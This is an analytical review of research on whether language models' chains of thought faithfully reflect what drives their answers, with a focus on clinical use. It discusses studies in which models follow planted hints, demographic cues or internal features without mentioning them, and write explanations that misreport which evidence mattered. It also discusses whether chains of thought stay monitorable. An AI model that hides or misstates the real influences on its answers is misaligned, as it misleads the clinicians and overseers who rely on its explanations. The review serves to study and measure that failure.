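A reader who sees only the final answer would learn far less than one who also sees the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the answer text in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the chain contained words that referred to the hint, while in 32.4% both did. Young found an extreme gap in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, whose chains referred to the hint 93.0% of the time and whose answers never did. Both comparisons relied on keyword searches, so the figures are approximate. But the gap is large enough to matter for clinical products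 that display only a rationale written with or after the answer.

Some hints are harder to use without revealing them in the chain of thought. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on eleven models. The simple hint is an answer in a block of metadata, which the model only has to copy. The complex hint gives the answer as a calculation, with letters standing for numbers (A = 0, B = 1, etc.). A model that needs written steps to do the calculation will leave evidence in its chain of thought. The results support this across the models. The replication is also stricter than the original because it uses only questions that each model could already answer correctly. Otherwise a model might follow the hint just because it had no answer of its own.

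The family doctor's "?PE" is a simple hint because a model can use it without any calculation. If the model had to combine five blood results into a risk score, its written steps would be more likely to show what it did.

Whether a hint is correct may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most hint tests use wrong answers as hints, so they may overstate how often a model would mention a colleague's correct guess.

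### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To support this claim, they ran a standard hint test on three small models. The test classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those traces.

One test replaced the reasoning with three dots and scored the trace 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it stayed the same. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test passed this one, and up to 60% did in one setting. Another test adjusted the model's parameters so that the model "unlearned" one reasoning step at a time, and a trace passed if unlearning any step changed the answer. For one model, at least half of the traces passed on every task and with every hint. A trace can therefore fail the hint test even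 though its steps affected the answer.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Imagine that the tool gives embolism a probability of 20% when the letter has no "?PE". If the engineer adds "?PE" but makes the model keep its old reasoning, the probability rises to 45%. This direct effect is 25 percentage points. She then removes "?PE" again and inserts the reasoning that the model wrote when it could see the note, and the probability is 55%. That indirect effect is 35 points, although the inserted reasoning never mentions the letter. With *P*(prompt, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer, the formulas are:

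direct effect = *P*(hinted, old) − *P*(plain, old)

indirect effect = *P*(plain, new) − *P*(plain, old)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every task, meaning that the hint changed what the models wrote and this text changed the answer. So the reasoning was more than a rationalisation added at the end. When the hint was the answer in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that the model copied the answer and then justified it.

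Their other argument is weaker. They suspected that many traces leave out the hint for lack of room, so they sampled 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions it. If *c* of the *n* traces that followed the hint mention it, the formula is:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. One model scored nearly 90% with 16 traces and the professor hint. But this score rises with *k* whenever any traces mention the hint. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, the score with 16 traces would be 81%, compared with 3% if the chance were 0.2%.

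Zaman and Srivastava note that the score hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. They take the difference between hints as a sign that the professor's opinion shaped the reasoning even where a trace did not mention it. But different underlying rates of mention could produce much the same pattern. Doctors also normally read one trace rather than sixteen.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test measures only whether a model reports a known influence. But the doctor reading trace A still needs the model to report the letter's influence, even if the letter affected the answer through the written argument.

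A perfect score on the hint test can also mislead. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes software around the model that removes a hint when the explanation doesn't acknowledge it, then runs the question again. The answer returns to what it was without the hint, so the case no longer counts as one where the hint changed the answer. The score is always 100% because the only cases left to count are those where the explanation acknowledged the hint. Such software could be valuable in a hospital because it stops unacknowledged hints from changing the answer, but its score does not show that the model has become better at describing what influences it.

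### How much depends on the judge

Researchers must decide whether each trace acknowledges the hint, and their method affects the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three LLMs also reviewed the traces that the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. When Young instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the hint, the rate was 69.7%.

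The size of the disagreement varied with the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Phrase search and LLM panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata tags give this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
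| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted two that they rejected. A trace might include the professor's view and a stated plan to consider the question independently, then end with the professor's answer. Such a trace mentions the hint but does not present it as a reason for the answer. The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Claude.

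Young doesn't claim that any of the three is correct, and he had no human judgements to compare them with. Zaman and Srivastava checked their LLM judge by hand. Its labels matched theirs in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the traces it labelled as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint. High agreement is easy to reach when most traces don't mention the hint, because a judge that labels every trace that way will usually be right. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons using only traces without any of the hint's words, and the findings held.

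The right standard depends on how the clinician uses the trace. A passing mention of the family doctor's letter is enough to warn her that the tool has read it, but she needs the stricter test to learn why the tool chose embolism.

### When an answer survives a deleted step

Tests that alter the reasoning have a different weakness. If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used that step, or it may have had enough other grounds for the answer. Suppose the engineer deletes the fourth step of trace A, about the swollen calf, and the tool still suggests embolism. The recent hip replacement and the low oxygen may be enough to support that answer, even if the calf had contributed to it.

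Lanham and colleagues cautioned that reasoning produced after the conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful, and that they had no independent way to know the model's real process. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports their caution. In its experiments, models that already strongly favoured one option mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when models had a weak preference. An unchanged answer may therefore be a sign of confidence.

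*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that, in one comparison of two models, removing the reasoning changed the more faithful model's answers less than the other's, so this measure wrongly ranked the less faithful model as more faithful.

A model's accuracy can also distort the results. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, and concluded that larger models tended to be less faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham and colleagues reproduced this trend in other models under certain conditions, then corrected for some models' habit of favouring particular answer letters. A weak model that nearly always picks A will pick it with or without reasoning, so it appears to ignore its reasoning. After the correction, the smaller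 models looked much more faithful, and the score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so the test may largely have measured how well each model could answer the questions.

A changed answer isn't conclusive either, because altered reasoning can change an answer just by being unusual. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, possibly because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

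In a clinical case, the patient's record stays in the prompt, so the model can still read about the calf there after the engineer deletes the sentence about it from the trace. She has to delete it from the record too. If the tool still suggests embolism, she can remove the hip operation in the same way, first alone and then together with the calf. An answer that changes only when both are gone would show that the tool used each as a backup for the other, which deleting one step at a time would have missed.

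## What the tests find in medical models

### Removing the evidence a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions it gave to models, although it is the one clinical study that Jiang and colleagues credit with altering a model's reasoning. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal.

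Jiang and colleagues correctly report that about one step in ten was causal (10% for GPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude). They also write that removing steps improved the answers about as often as it harmed them, but the numbers don't support that.

Afolabi and colleagues calculated a damage rate and a rescue rate. The damage rate is the share of removals that made the answer wrong, among questions the model had first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the share that made the answer right, among questions it had first answered wrongly. GPT-5 had a damage rate of 5% and a rescue rate of 31%, but it had first answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 wrongly. On average, removing a step therefore made about 4.6 correct answers wrong (5% of 92) and about 2.5 wrong answers right (31% of 8). Removals harmed GPT-5's answers more often than they helped, although the researchers concluded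 the opposite. The same calculation gives 9.5 answers made wrong and 2.0 made right for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini.

Accuracy therefore fell from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. The paper's text gives Claude's drop as one percentage point, but its table shows eight, which fits the damage and rescue rates.

Even the figure of one in ten is weak evidence that the other steps were post-hoc rationalisation. In the printed example, a baby has repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of microbes, which together suggest a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but left in his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, along with the hair and the blood cells. So a model that had used every clue would still give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues call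 their result a lower bound on causal influence because they removed only one step at a time.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

The same researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy dropped to 26%, 20% and 13%.

An automatic search for phrases such as "based on the hint" found no acknowledgement of the hints in any explanation by GPT-5 or Gemini. Claude acknowledged 51% of the wrong hints but none of the correct ones, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with logic puzzles. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option in 80% of cases, whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

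Telling a model that the answer is B is close to giving it an instruction, so a family doctor's "?PE" would probably sway a model less often. The models also had only two to four sentences to explain their reasoning. They may have mentioned the hint in hidden reasoning that neither the researchers nor a clinician could read.

One cue had little effect. When the researchers gave the models three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B on the next question 1% to 2% of the time. Older models had often followed such patterns in Turpin and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

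Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 health questions from the Reddit forum AskDocs. The physicians rated medical accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 for GPT-5 and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay readers trusted the two about equally (3.98 and 3.83). They trusted Gemini's replies more when the physicians rated them more accurate (a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but their trust in GPT-5's replies was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings (0.03). The lay readers also found GPT-5's replies harder to understand when the physicians rated them more complete.

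This comparison concerns accuracy and plausibility. The replies were short pieces of advice that showed no reasoning, and no reader could have seen what caused them. The lay group was also small and young, with a mean age of about 25.

### Are correct answers less faithful?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. They defined three measures:

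- **Explanation Stability Index:** how similar a model's explanations are when it answers the same question ten times. Software converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index is the average similarity across all 45 pairs.
- **Causal Faithfulness Score:** the share of clinical concepts cited in the explanation that change the answer when the researchers remove them from the question.
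- **Perturbation Stability Score:** the share of three reworded versions of the question that get the same answer as the original.

Only the Causal Faithfulness Score tests whether the cited reasons affected the answer. A model could repeat the same false explanation ten times and get a perfect stability index. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, had a stability index of 0.88 but a causal score of 0.13, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the least stable explanations (0.66) and the highest causal score (0.33).

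Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. It was lower for correct answers in every model, with the smallest gap in OpenBioLLM (0.25 versus 0.32) and the largest in MiniMax (0.09 versus 0.41). Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then justify them in plausible clinical language.

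Easy questions could produce the same pattern. They often contain several clues to one diagnosis, so removing any one clue doesn't change the answer, and models usually get them right. Bolla and colleagues classed questions as easy, medium or hard by how often the six models answered them correctly. MiniMax's causal score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, which fits this explanation. They don't compare correct and incorrect answers within the same level of difficulty. Doing so would help separate the two explanations.

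An experiment outside medicine comes closer to separating them, because it used only questions the model had already answered correctly. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on the academic questions of MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it depended more on its written reasoning on the tasks where it was less accurate.

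Jia and Mu mostly changed numbers in the mathematics problems and words in the others, so the three figures are hard to compare. But the pattern also appeared within MMLU, where all subjects had the same format and the same kinds of error. The rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

Chance could also cause the paradox. Suppose a model ignores every concept it cites. On an easy question it picks A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, so two runs give different answers 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). On a hard question it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, so two runs give different answers 48% of the time. This model would score about 0.10 on the easy question and 0.48 on the hard one, although the cited concepts had no effect on either.

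Bolla and colleagues report no control for answers that would have changed if the model had simply been asked the same question again. Causal scores were higher where a model's answers were less consistent (the correlation between score and consistency was −0.47). They take this as a warning that consistent answers can hide shortcuts, but random changes in the answers would also produce this pattern.

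One of their printed examples raises the same doubt. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with facial abnormalities and a heart defect. It cited five concepts, three of which the researchers counted as causal. Two of those three were DiGeorge syndrome itself and underactive parathyroid glands, but the printed case names neither, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

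The scores show that a clinician shouldn't assume each finding in a model's explanation was necessary for its answer, but they don't establish that explanations are less faithful when the answer is correct.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting a diagnosis just because two models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But repeated attempts by the same model at the same question shared only about 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, so much of the difference between models may be variation that also occurs within one model.

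### Changing the question and damaging the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest of the medical tests, with 14 models and 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They made small clinical changes to the questions, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic", turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or changing the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed.

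In one example, an edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 open-weight models, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases, which Xu and colleagues call the chain-decoupling rate. The rate was similar, at 74.3%, when an LLM judge looked for the meaning of the change and not just the new word.

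The rate is less alarming than it looks, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and they never both found that the correct answer had clearly changed. A model that read the new age, correctly judged it irrelevant and didn't mention it would still count as decoupled.

The reasoning mentioned the edit in 10.5% of cases. In another 16.6%, the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit. These cases are more worrying for a clinician, because something in the patient's description may have changed the advice without appearing in the explanation.

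Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step, replacing a key word, inserting an irrelevant sentence or swapping two steps, and then had the model continue. In 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. But accuracy can stay the same when answers change, if as many become correct as become wrong. The question also remained in the prompt, so a model could solve it again from the beginning.

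Finally, they asked nine of the open-weight models to answer without writing any reasoning. The typical model did about as well (a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly), and Llama-3.1-8B did 12.1 points better. If models don't need written steps to answer these questions, damaging the steps should do little harm, as the tests found. The result might differ for cases the models find harder, judging by Jia and Mu's evidence.

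Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't help cause the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what caused the answer. They note that decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer, but their tests don't measure whether it does.

### Models that read images

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The models were LLaVA-Med and a small version of MedGemma. Each model wrote a short piece of reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and worked out which answer the edited text implied. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and counted how often it adopted that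 answer. Their main results come from about 500 closed questions per model, mostly yes-or-no.

The result depended on how they gave the text back to the model. LLaVA-Med gave the answer the text implied in 33.3% of cases when the text appeared in the prompt as "Evidence", but in 73.5% when it appeared as reasoning the model had just written. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing a clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so chance and wording explain little of the effect. Bolla and colleagues' test has no comparison of this kind.

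Labeling the text as the model's own had a different effect from placing it where the model's reasoning would be. LLaVA-Med adopted only 16.0% of the edits when the prompt introduced them as "your own earlier finding". MedGemma showed no such effect, but it followed a note attributed to a senior radiologist slightly more often than the same note attributed to a medical student (46.1% against 42.5%).

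Even the 73.5% doesn't show that the reasoning described how LLaVA-Med read the image. Its reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and one printed example is a statement that the outline of the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, this statement already contains the answer. Editing it changes the model's conclusion, but doesn't show whether the model used the heart's size or something else in the image.

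Both models followed some edits much less often than others. When the reasoning came just before the answer, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits about whether a finding was present but only 17.2% of edits about which side it was on. For MedGemma, the figures were 74.3% and 47.4%. The figures for side come from just 29 and 38 questions. Still, a mistake about side can lead to an operation on the wrong part of the body, so an average score could hide an important weakness.

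Having the image gave limited protection against false text. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% with its original reasoning to 47.6% with the edited version in the prompt. The edited text changed 55.9% of its answers when it had the scan and 68.3% when the researchers replaced the scan with a grey rectangle. Bhowal and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Moll and colleagues gave a chest X-ray model misleading cues, such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a box drawn on the image. The text cues changed the model's explanations more than the image cues did.

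### When race, sex or age moves the answer

Hint tests can find only the influences that a researcher thinks to plant. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead had an LLM list the concepts in each question, such as age or mental status, and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They measured how far each change shifted the model's answers and how often its explanations cited that concept as a reason. The score is the correlation between the two:

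faithfulness = correlation(effect of each concept, how often explanations cite it)

Suppose a patient's sex has an effect of 0.8 on the answers, and blood pressure and temperature each have an effect of 0.1. If the explanations cite sex 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, the score is 1. If they never cite sex but cite the other two 90% of the time, the score is −1.

In a non-clinical example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

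They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MedQA and found misleading claims in the models' explanations about which evidence had influenced their answers. In one question, the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations left it out. A clinician would want to know about that influence even though mental status is a legitimate medical reason for an answer.

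Age and sex can also be legitimate reasons for a model to change its answer. Xu and colleagues found that changing them shifted accuracy on MedQA by one to seven points, depending on the model, and they caution that a changed answer may be reasonable. But some changes were dangerous, as when a model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from urgent to non-urgent after a demographic swap. The two clinicians reviewed 75 answers that had changed after various edits, and both judged 10 of them (13.3%) harmful.

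*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding a demographic description to MedQA questions changed 20.3% of answers across six models. It also notes that researchers rarely compare such figures with the share of answers that change when the same question is asked again. If 12% changed when the questions were repeated, for example, the demographic description would account for only about 8 of the 20 percentage points.

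In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested the effect of race by changing a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's activity on hospital discharge summaries into thousands of features. In two small Gemma-2 models, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison.

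The researchers strengthened this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature linked to white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models named the patient's race on a separate line, as the prompt required, but a keyword search found no mention of race in any of their reasoning. In one published example, the model instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

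The explanations clearly omitted what the researchers had changed, but race alone may not have caused the effect. The feature also responds to drugs and violence, so strengthening it may have suggested a violent patient directly. The size of the increase depends on how much the researchers strengthened the feature, so it doesn't measure how much a patient's race affects these models in ordinary use.

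Bias can also appear in an explanation while the answer stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that when a model is told a patient's demographic group, it may add assumptions about the patient's lifestyle, sensitivity to pain, or likelihood of taking medicines as prescribed. A test that compares only the answers would miss this, but a doctor who read the explanation might treat the patient differently. None of these experiments measured the effect of a patient's income.

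### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models and material | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | 3 hosted models, 100 exam questions | Removed a quoted clue from the question | 10% to 12% of removals changed the answer |
| Afolabi and colleagues | The same | Added a wrong hint | Models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases; only Claude acknowledged any hints (51%) |
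| Bolla and colleagues | 6 models, 150 exam questions | Removed a cited concept from the question | 23.3% of removals changed the answer |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 open-weight models, 800 benchmark questions | Edited a clinical detail in the question | Neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 models, up to 800 benchmark questions | Damaged the written reasoning | Accuracy moved by 1.6 points or less in 11 models |
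| Bhowal and colleagues | 2 vision-language models, about 500 closed questions each | Changed one detail in the reasoning | Models adopted the implied answer in 33.3% to 73.5% of cases |
| Matton and colleagues | 3 hosted models, exam questions | Changed or removed one concept in the question | Some explanations misreported which evidence mattered |
| Ahsan and Wallace | 2 small models, 500 hospital summaries | Strengthened an internal feature linked to Black patients | "Yes" answers rose by 51 and 80 points; no reasoning mentioned race |

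The most consistent finding across the studies is that models can change their answers because of a hint, a clinical detail or an internal feature without mentioning it. This happened in models of different sizes and from different developers.

The tests disagree on whether answers depend on the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues found almost no dependence, whereas Bhowal and colleagues found it in most cases when they placed the edited text directly before the answer. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy after letting the models continue reasoning from the damaged text, which gave them a chance to recover. Bhowal and colleagues allowed no further reasoning and counted changes to one particular answer. Their edits also contradicted the model's conclusion, while deleting a step or adding an irrelevant sentence may leave it intact.

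MedGemma shows how much the choice of test matters. Bolla and colleagues gave its 27-billion-parameter version a causal score of 0.23, while Bhowal and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter version followed 61.6% of edits to its reasoning. The two studies used different versions and questions, but their tests also measure different things. A model may keep its answer when one of several clues is removed, yet change it when the reasoning is edited to state the opposite conclusion.

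Training a model to reason gives no simple advantage either. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a decoupling rate of only 50.9% in Xu and colleagues' test, but mainly because its answers often changed (35.8% of cases) while its reasoning did not reflect the edit.

### From exam questions to patient notes

A MedQA question is a short, clear case with one correct answer among a few options. A patient's notes can run to many pages and mention the same finding several times, so removing one mention would often leave the model's answer unchanged. Results from removing clues therefore apply poorly to notes. The failure to acknowledge hints is a more direct concern, because notes also contain old diagnoses and other doctors' opinions, which can act as hints.

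Ahsan and Wallace used text from real hospital records, but even they asked a yes-or-no question. A doctor usually wants a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. If the mention of the swollen calf were deleted from the record in the embolism case, the tool might move embolism from first place to third, and a single answer letter can't show that change. Jiang and colleagues recommend extending these tests to lists of diagnoses with reasons.

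Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and many of those Xu and colleagues tested are much smaller than the hosted models that companies build clinical products on. Better models will probably find exam questions easier, so their answers may stay the same even when more clues are removed. A lower score would not necessarily mean that their explanations were less faithful. Researchers will need cases hard enough that new models need written steps to solve them, and a control that repeats each case unchanged.

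Hint results may also change between versions of a model, since three models tested on the same questions acknowledged anywhere from none to about half of the wrong hints. A hospital can run this test without access to a model's internals. It could add a wrong referral diagnosis to old cases, run them through the product it plans to buy, and count how often the advice changes and how often the displayed reasoning mentions the referral.

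## Expert audits of whether the written reasoning is medically sound

A doctor at work can judge whether the displayed reasoning is medically sound, though she can't delete a line from the record and run the model again. If errors in the reasoning mostly accompany wrong answers, she could use them to spot bad advice, even when the text misdescribes how the model reached it. Several groups have looked for such errors, some using doctors as judges and others using LLMs.

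### GPT-4's rationales in 2024

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4 could imitate the ways doctors reason. They took MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so the model had to name the disease itself. They then wrote five prompts with worked solutions to the same two example cases, varying only the instruction and the style of the solutions. In one example, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless and drowsy after hip surgery and has pinpoint bleeding in the skin of her chest. The answer is fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks small blood vessels.

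| Prompt | How the worked solution reaches fat embolism | GPT-4's accuracy on 498 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Lists the surgery, the bleeding and the breathing trouble, then names the disease | 76% |
| Intuitive | Recognises the combination of findings as a sign of fat embolism | 77% |
| Analytic | Explains how fat in the blood vessels causes each finding | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | Lists six possible causes, then uses the bleeding to choose one | 78% |
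| Bayesian | Starts with a probability of 0.05% and raises it with each finding, up to 60% | 72% |

Savage and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the four diagnostic prompts and the ordinary one, though they had expected the diagnostic prompts to do better. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 34% with the differential diagnosis prompt and 38% with the ordinary one, a difference that could also be due to chance.

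One explanation the researchers offer is that GPT-4 found its answers in its own way and then wrote them up in the requested style, which would make the rationales post-hoc rationalisations. People can also write in a style without following the method. For example, in the other worked solution for the Bayesian prompt, the researchers raise the probability of a heart attack to 55% and then diagnose a different condition.

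Two of the paper's authors, both specialists in internal medicine, then checked 100 of GPT-4's differential diagnosis rationales for false logic and inaccuracies. They didn't see the question or the correct answer, or know whether GPT-4 had got it right. They found errors in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. The paper also gives an average of 0.11 errors per rationale for right answers, but if both figures count the same errors, the average must be at least 0.18.

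Savage and colleagues conclude that a rationale helps a doctor assess whether an answer is true, though it offers no guarantee.

### When a flaw is a useful warning

The value of the warning depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as on the two error rates. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers with a flawed rationale, and *f* the share of right answers with a flawed rationale. Then:

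chance that an answer with a flawed rationale is wrong = *w* × *s* ÷ (*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *f*)

GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions correctly with this prompt. In 100 answers, the reviewers would find flaws in about 14 of the 78 right ones and 14 of the 22 wrong ones. A doctor who sees a flaw should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong from 22% to about 50%. If she sees none, she should lower it to 11%.

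The same two error rates give very different results for a tool that is more or less accurate:

| Accuracy of the tool | Answers that are wrong when the rationale has a flaw | Answers that are wrong when it has none |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (GPT-4 on the journal cases) | 88% | 45% |
| 78% (GPT-4 on the exam questions) | 50% | 11% |
| 95% (an invented tool) | 16% | 2% |

With the 95% accurate tool, a doctor who rejected every answer with a flawed rationale would reject 17 right answers for every 3 wrong ones. The share of right answers with flawed rationales would have to fall to about 3.4% before a flaw meant an even chance of a wrong answer. On the hardest cases, by contrast, a flawed rationale strongly suggests a wrong answer, but even when the rationale has no flaws, the answer is wrong almost half the time.

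A flaw is therefore a better reason to recheck the record than to reject the advice. At any of these accuracies, finding one raises the probability that the answer is wrong, and rechecking takes a few minutes.

The figures of 65% and 18% are uncertain. If the audited answers were as accurate as the rest, only about 22 were wrong, and with a sample that small, the true rate behind the 65% could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 80%. The reviewers also couldn't check the rationales against the case. They could have objected to trace B's claim that a clear X-ray confirms a clot, but they couldn't have known that the 2019 clot was the brother's. A doctor with the patient's record could catch that, although in a busy clinic she might miss errors that a reviewer would find.

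The audit also did not compare these doctors with others who saw the case and the answer without a rationale. A doctor who knows enough to spot a false statement about fat embolism may already know that the diagnosis is wrong, in which case the rationale adds little.

### Reasoning about real clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks, including diagnosis, coding, summarising, and extracting information from notes. The tasks used health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages rather than short, tidy exam questions. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked for a step-by-step analysis first.

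Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower on average when the prompt asked them to reason. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines accuracy with other measures. The weakest fifth of the models lost 9.9% of their score, while the strongest fifth lost 5.8%. The researchers tried four other pairs of prompts on four of the models, and reasoning lowered the scores each time.

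They also sorted the explanations of four models into ten groups by length and compared scores with and without reasoning on the same cases. Reasoning lowered scores more when the explanations were longer, and for GPT-4o the loss grew from roughly 5% to 15%. Because the cases were the same, the loss can't be explained just by hard cases getting longer explanations. But models may write more when they are already likely to get a case wrong, so the length may not cause the loss. The loss was smaller when the explanation covered more of the medical concepts in the record. Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in explanations that ended in a wrong answer.

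To find out what kinds of error the explanations contained, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 judge four models on three tasks that use hospital records, two about diagnosis and one about predicting death:

| Error in the explanation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B (a medical model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or false claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Important facts omitted | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
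| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

Wu and colleagues name false claims and omissions as the main failures, but nearly all the omissions came from Me-LLaMA. For the other three models, false claims were much more common than omissions. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 cases and confirmed at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged. That figure doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. As the judge, o3 also had the correct answer, which makes mistakes easier to find than they would be for a doctor still working out the diagnosis.

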